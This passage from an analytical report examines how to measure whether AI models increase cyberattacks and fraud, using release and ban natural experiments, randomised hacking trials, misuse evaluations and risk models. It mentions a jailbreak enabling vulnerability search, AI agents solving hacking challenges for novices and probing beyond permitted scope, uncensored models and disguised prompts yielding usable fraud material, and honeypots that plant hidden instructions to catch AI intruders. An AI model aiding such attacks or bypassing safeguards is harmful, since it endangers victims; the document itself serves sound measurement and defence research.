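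### Before and after a release or a ban

If AI helps attackers, attacks should increase when a better model comes out and fall when attackers lose access to it. The simplest test compares the number of attacks after such an event with the number the earlier trend predicts. Suppose a firm had 100 incidents in May and its count had been growing by 2.9% a month. The trend predicts about 318 for June to August combined. If the firm then records 350, the estimated effect is a 10% increase. An analyst who ignored the trend and expected 100 a month would estimate 17%.

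The release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 looks like a good opportunity for this test. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the US government banned non-citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions after the jailbreak problem was addressed.

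In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman reports that surveys by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos in June and September showed no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The surveys are useful evidence because they don't depend on security companies or on victims' calls for help.

A poll could miss a moderate rise, though. If each poll asked 1,000 people and 10% reported an incident in June, the September share would have to be about 2.6 percentage points higher, or roughly a quarter, before the difference exceeded the margin of error. The polls also covered individuals and ended before October, so they don't contradict the response firms, whose clients are mostly organisations.

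Fable 5's first release is a weak natural experiment. It lasted only three days, which gave attackers very little time to adopt the model, and companies often discover break-ins weeks later. Attackers could also use other models throughout. Anthropic was unable to suspend only non-citizens, so it suspended everyone, which left no American users with access to serve as a comparison group. The two releases also differed, because the jailbreak no longer worked on the version that returned.

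When a new model is released, defenders get it too, and may use it to find more flaws or detect more attacks, so a rise in recorded attacks just after a release could come from better detection. If criminals take months to build tools around the model, attacks will change gradually rather than jump at the release date, and the change will be hard to distinguish from the existing trend.

Account bans may be a better way to isolate the effect of AI, because they affect specific attackers at a known time. When a developer bans a group, researchers could follow that group's attacks for the next few weeks. If the attacks stop until the group finds another model, it probably depended on AI. If they continue at the same pace, AI was mainly a convenience.

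Testing whether attacks stop after a developer bans an account requires linking the banned account to attacks on real victims. Developers know when they banned the account, while security vendors and response firms know when the attacks stopped. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, recommend that developers and threat intelligence teams build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious activity. Such a database would make these tests possible if it recorded dates precisely and included bans that had no visible effect.

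Even with good records, a fall in attacks after a ban may have causes other than the loss of AI. Developers are most likely to notice an account when it is unusually active, so its activity would probably have fallen anyway. The developer may also have warned the victims, or the attackers may have reduced their attacks because they knew they had been caught. Comparing banned groups with similar groups that the developer caught a few weeks later would help with the first problem, because both were active at the start. It would not help with the other two.

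A ban also measures only the advantage of one model over the attackers' next best option, not the uplift from AI as a whole.

### How 84% use can mean 9% more attacks

The share of attacks that involve AI has a simple relationship to the number of attacks AI adds. Let s be the share of attacks in which attackers used AI, and f the fraction of those attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Out of 100 attacks, 100 × s used AI, and 100 × s × f exist only because of it. Without AI there would have been 100 × (1 − sf), so AI increased the number of attacks by a factor of

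1 ÷ (1 − sf)

CBS News reported a figure of 84% from a Semperis survey. If a tenth of the attacks counted in that figure needed AI, then 8.4 out of every 100 attacks would not have happened without it, and AI multiplied the number of attacks by 1 ÷ 0.916, or 1.09. If half of them needed AI, the factor is 1 ÷ 0.58, or 1.72. The 84% figure is therefore compatible with AI having increased attacks by 9% or by 72%.

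The 84% may be a share of victims, in which case the share of attacks could be much lower, such as the 28% in the earlier example. The table gives the factor for both values of s.

| Fraction of AI-enabled attacks that needed AI (f) | s = 28% | s = 84% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 1.16 | 1.72 |
| 100% | 1.39 | 6.25 |

When f is low, the value of s hardly matters. Nearly all surveys and vendor reports try to measure s, although f is at least as important and much less certain.

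Evidence about attackers' methods doesn't determine f either. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), a roundup of mostly vendor research, finds that phishing, stolen credentials and exposed services are still central risks, and that 75% of completed investigations in one study involved identity or privilege. This suggests that AI has not given attackers many new techniques, but it doesn't show that f is small, because the hacker with the $50 breaches might not have tried 1,200 websites by hand.

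The formula can also be solved for f, the share of AI-enabled attacks that needed AI. If AI caused the whole 1.47-fold rise among the seven firms, and attackers had not used it a year earlier, then sf would be 1 − 1 ÷ 1.47, or 0.32. With s at 84%, f would have to be about 38%. With s at 28%, AI could not explain the whole rise even if every AI-enabled attack had needed it.

However, attackers were already using AI in October 2025, so a year-on-year comparison measures the change in uplift, along with everything else that changed. If g is the growth that would have happened without AI, then

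year-on-year ratio = g × (1 − sf last year) ÷ (1 − sf this year)

If 10% of attacks depended on AI in 2025 and 30% in 2026, and nothing else changed, the ratio of 2026 attacks to 2025 attacks would be 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or 1.29. If 30% depended on AI in both years, the ratio would be 1. The flat counts at Sophos and Huntress therefore don't show that AI didn't help attackers. The counts would also be flat if AI had helped just as much the year before, or if better defences had cancelled out a growing advantage.

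The formula counts every attack equally, so it leaves out changes in severity. In the example where AI adds 9% more attacks, if it also doubled the damage of every attack that used it, total damage would be about twice what it would have been without AI. If AI instead added only small attacks that each did a tenth of the usual damage, the total would rise by less than 1%. Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed level, which is closer to the second case, but one company's data for October is too little to show which case is right, and a theft as large as the one from Binance could outweigh thousands of minor intrusions.

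## Checking incident data against experiments and risk models

Experiments fill some of the gaps in incident reports, because researchers see every failed attempt and decide who gets a model and who doesn't. But they can't let participants break into real systems, such as a hospital's, so participants attack practice systems that usually have no defenders.

### Hacking with and without AI

Aguirre and colleagues at the research institute RAND ran a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute from September 2025 to January 2026. They gave 157 people three chains of hacking challenges. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

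On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

That doesn't show AI made no difference. Suppose half of the participants were novices, and their completion rate was 30% without AI and 48% with it. The 95% range for the increase would run from about −3 to 39 points, so the result would be consistent with AI giving no help or with it more than doubling the completion rate.

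AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to keep going. In real crime, this would probably bring in more newcomers, and so produce volume uplift, rather than improve the attacks of existing gangs.

Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither difference was statistically significant. This comparison leaves out everyone who gave up. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, but slowly, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, so the true gain could be larger.

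In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with a newer model and an agent. They recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack to find weaknesses in a network. They paired participants with similar experience and randomly chose one of each pair to use Claude Code, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The others could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network, with only its outermost part reachable from outside.

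| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, weighted by severity | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Participants who reached internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

The participant with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Efficacy uplift was 13 ÷ 3, or about 4.3, for reaching the internal systems, the measure closest to a successful attack. This figure is imprecise because there were so few participants. Treating the two groups as independent gives a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 13.

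Yu and colleagues also let the agent work alone. It scored 76, more than the average participant in either group, but never reached an internal system. This fits the incident record, in which operators of several serious intrusions directed an agent step by step. However, the result comes from a single run with one model.

Fifteen of the participants with AI also attacked systems outside the permitted area, compared with two of those without AI. Criminals have no permitted area, but an agent that probes more machines than necessary could be easier for a defender to notice. AI-enabled attacks might then be overrepresented among the attacks that victims detect.

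*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that in a hacking contest, experienced teams gained a lot from AI agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that didn't. In the RAND trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants, though that evidence was weak. The contest had many more participants, but if teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, the two groups may have differed in other ways. The RAND and Yu trials avoided this problem by assigning AI at random.

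These studies also express uplift in different units. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label for such studies because the word specifies neither the design nor the quantity being estimated. An increase of 18 percentage points is a 1.6-fold uplift if the success rate rises from 30% to 48%, and a 10-fold uplift if it rises from 2% to 20%. Comparing a trial with incident data therefore requires both success rates, not just the difference.

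### How quickly the results go out of date

The RAND trial tested chatbots from 2025. Some of the same researchers later gave the challenges to Claude Code, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, and all of them for a total of under $20. The operator gave simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

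The first randomised trial gives a rough baseline for this result, which did not itself come from a randomised trial. Almost nobody had completed the harder chains in eight hours without AI, so the uplift on those tasks is now very large. It is hard to quantify, because dividing by a success rate close to zero can give almost any answer.

The trial began in the same month that Anthropic detected GTG-1002, yet it found little uplift. This may also be because the trial's novices asked a chatbot for advice and then had to carry it out themselves, whereas the GTG-1002 hackers had built a framework that let Claude act directly as an agent.

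Even Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models. The AI Security Institute measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, at a success rate of 80%. If that pace had continued from August 2025 to December 2026, the tasks would now be

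2^(16 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 11 times as long

The institute's earlier estimate of eight months would make them four times as long. Neither figure means that attackers succeed four or eleven times as often, because real networks have defenders and criminals take time to adopt new tools. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may be helping defenders too, which a test against passive systems leaves out.

Analysts should therefore compare a trial with incidents from the period when attackers had models similar to those it tested. The RAND result is a reasonable check on claims about chatbots in 2025, but it gives little reason to doubt a report about agents in late 2026.

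### Decoy servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, is a computer that researchers put online as bait. It has no legitimate users, so anyone who uses it is an intruder. Researchers can record the attack without waiting for a victim to notice or report it.

Researchers can look for AI attackers by hiding an instruction in the text that a decoy server returns, such as an order to run an unusual but harmless command. An ordinary script will ignore the instruction and a person will probably find it suspicious, but a language model may obey it. The response time helps distinguish a model from a person who ran the command out of curiosity.

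Suppose a set of decoys records a million attempted attacks, and in ten of them the intruder follows the planted instruction within seconds. If tests show that models follow it a fifth of the time, about 50 of the attempts involved AI, or 0.005%. Unlike a collection of news stories, this data includes failed attacks and gives the total number of attempts.

The percentage would still be a poor measure of serious crime. Most attempts on an exposed server come from programs that scan the whole internet, and one such program can account for thousands of them. A gang that picks its victims carefully may never touch a decoy. A fall in the count could also mean that newer models follow hidden instructions less often, so researchers would have to keep testing how often current models follow them.

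### 20,088 graded answers about fraud

Fraud is harder to study this way because the target is a person, so researchers at the AI Security Institute tested the models' answers instead. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. Each conversation used twelve fixed prompts, two for each stage of the crime from planning to scaling up. The 1,674 conversations gave 20,088 tests in total.

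Another model, GPT-4.1, graded every answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. One measured whether a criminal could use the answer directly, and the other whether it provided more than a web search would. On the first scale, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or only generic information. On the second, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Only 5.6% of answers contained material that was ready to use.

The 88.5% has a margin of error of 0.2 points, but that covers only random variation between answers, not mistakes by the grader. The grader's agreement with human experts on this scale was 0.72, where 1 is perfect. No one measured what a criminal could find with a search engine. Experts judged that from experience, so the comparison with a world without AI is partly a guess.

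The average over fourteen models also understates what a determined criminal could get, because criminals can choose the most helpful model. Two of the fourteen were "uncensored", like the altered models that members of The Gentlemen used, and these two gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of their answers. If each attempt had an independent 22.5% chance of success, five attempts would produce something usable 72% of the time (1 − 0.775⁵ ≈ 0.72). But a model that fails once may keep failing on the same request, so the real figure is probably lower.

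Scores also rose, by 0.86 points on the first scale and 1.20 on the second, when the prompts disguised the request, for example as research for a security presentation. The low scores therefore partly measure how well safeguards work against direct requests, rather than what the models can do.

Mai and colleagues did not test whether any of the material would deceive a victim, but they cite an experiment in which 11% of senior volunteers fell for phishing emails written by AI. To estimate uplift from that result, researchers would also need to know what percentage of similar volunteers fall for emails written by people. If that rate were 10%, AI would have made little difference to the success rate, though it could still let a criminal send far more emails.

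### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Experiments measure one step or one type of attack. Murray and colleagues tried to estimate AI's effect on total losses by modelling nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it.

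Some risk models break an attack's chance of success into steps. If an attack has three steps, and attackers who reach each one complete it 50%, 40% and 50% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 10% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). If AI raises the middle step to 60%, the total becomes 15%, an efficacy uplift of 1.5.

Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI would change each number. The experts imagined a model that could solve a particular task from one of two public hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value fell within that range. They revised their answers after a group discussion.

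Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert reviewed the results.

A simulation then combined the estimates. Each run picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

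With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. They fell for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage, partly because the simulated experts thought this AI would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also identified a cause unrelated to hacking, which is that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had.

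The formula they used for quantities such as damage shows why this matters:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the most likely baseline damage is $1 million, with a low of $0.1 million and a high of $20 million, so the average is $4.0 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value but gives $3 million as the highest, the average drops to $1.2 million. Expected losses fall by 70%, although the expert never suggested that AI makes a typical attack less damaging. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI was useless to these attackers, and the same problem may have lowered the estimates in the other seven.

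A comparison with the human experts supports the same conclusion. On small-company ransomware, the two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were much higher, sometimes more than ten times as high. Nobody knows the true value, so we can't tell from this difference which group was right.

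Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so their figure of seven out of nine also doesn't represent cybercrime as a whole. They describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers could get around every safeguard and did not model how defenders would respond.

The results also depend partly on incident reports. The baselines draw on the cybersecurity press, police and government figures, and data from security vendors. Some baseline errors cancel out. If the estimated number of gangs is double the true number both with and without AI, the ratio is still correct. Errors in success rates may not cancel, because AI has much more room to improve a step that succeeds half the time than one that nearly always works. The experts have also read the same threat reports, so agreement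 between their estimates and those reports should count for less than agreement with a trial.

### When the data support no answer

Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were becoming more harmful. Their framework compares the trend in how often a harm occurs with the trend in opportunities for it to occur. For chatbots and self-harm, for example, they estimated that harmful conversations grew 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025 while relevant conversations tripled, so harm per relevant conversation fell.

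For finance, they asked how many firms with at least 1,000 employees suffered a data breach as a result of an AI-enabled attack. They compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025, mostly using Verizon's breach reports:

| Confirmed breaches in finance and insurance | To October 2024 | To October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms known to be large | 117 | 50 |
| Firms of unknown size | 648 | 892 |
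| All firms | 927 | 1,300 |

Breaches at large firms fell by more than half while the total rose by 40%. But most firms' size was unknown, and moving a modest number of them into the "large" category would reverse the fall. Verizon's contributors also change from year to year. The AI Incident Database had too few matching cases to help, with one in the first year and two in the second.

The number of opportunities was even less certain, because nobody counts attacks that fail or go unnoticed. No source separated breaches by how much AI the attackers had used. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks on finance now involve some AI, which makes AI-assisted attacks almost the same category as sophisticated attacks in general. They labeled the question "unclassifiable".

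It was right to report "unclassifiable" rather than "no change", which readers may take to mean that the risk is stable. The label also shows regulators which data are missing. Financial firms already report breaches to authorities, so the authorities may have enough information to answer the question.

### Combining reports with an experiment

When reports and experiments disagree, an analyst can average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose incident reports imply an uplift of 2.0 and an experiment implies 1.2. As with the growth ratios for October, the calculation uses logarithms. The standard error is 0.2 for the reports and 0.3 for the experiment, and each source's weight is 1 divided by its standard error squared:

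weight of reports = 1 ÷ 0.2² = 25

weight of experiment = 1 ÷ 0.3² ≈ 11.1

combined logarithm = (25 × ln 2.0 + 11.1 × ln 1.2) ÷ (25 + 11.1) ≈ 0.536

Converting back gives a combined uplift of 1.71. The incident reports influence this figure most because they look more precise, perhaps only because there are many of them. But their standard error accounts only for random variation. If companies mainly publish their most dramatic cases, collecting more reports will not bring the average closer to the truth.

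To allow for this, the analyst adds a second source of uncertainty. A bias with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale means that the reports could plausibly be wrong by a factor of up to about 2.7 in either direction. Their weight becomes

1 ÷ (0.2² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.4

The experiment now counts for more, and the combined uplift falls to 1.35. The table shows the result for other allowances.

| Standard deviation of the bias | Combined uplift | 95% range |
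|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.71 | 1.23 to 2.37 |
| 0.25 | 1.52 | 0.99 to 2.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.81 to 2.26 |
| 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.71 to 2.20 |

An analyst who made no allowance for bias would conclude that AI clearly helps attackers, but with an allowance of 0.5, the range includes the possibility of no uplift. More reports with the same bias would hardly change this. Even if there were so many that their random error disappeared, the combined uplift would rise only from 1.35 to 1.37.

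The experiment needs an allowance too, because its models may be out of date, its volunteers are not criminals and its targets don't defend themselves. An analyst who adjusts only the incident reports assumes that laboratory results carry over perfectly to real crime. If both sources get an allowance of 0.5, the combined uplift is 1.58, with a range from 0.7 to 3.4.

The two sources must also measure the same thing. A trial of hacking skill estimates efficacy uplift, so it makes no sense to average its result with an estimate of growth in the total number of attacks.

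### Who should set the allowance

The two estimates aren't enough to determine how large the allowance for bias should be. The reports' figure is 1.67 times the experiment's, but the 95% range for that ratio runs from 0.8 to 3.4. Since the range includes 1, the gap could be due to chance, and estimating the bias requires other evidence.

It would be better for a panel of investigators, statisticians and insurers to choose the allowance. The companies that publish the reports and their critics shouldn't choose it, because each could pick the value that gives the answer they prefer. The panel should fix the value before seeing the experiment's result and publish its reasons. Analysts should still show a table like the one above, so that readers who disagree with the panel can look up the answer for a different value.

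The panel could start with past claims that someone later checked against better evidence, such as an attacker's own logs. It would have to draw these claims at random instead of using famous false alarms. For each claim, it would divide the reported figure by the checked one and take the logarithm. The spread of those logarithms, minus the part due to chance, suggests the size of the allowance. Their average shows whether reports tend to be too high or too low. If reports were 20% too high on average, the analyst would first divide the 2.0 by 1.2, and the combined uplift would fall from 1.35 to 1.30.

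The panel could also test its allowances for bias on new experiments. Before each experiment, it would use incident reports to predict a 95% range for the result, allowing for bias in both the reports and the experiment. If far fewer than 95% of the results fell inside the predicted ranges, at least one allowance would be too small. Repeating the same tasks with newer models would help show whether the allowance for the reports or the experiments was too small.
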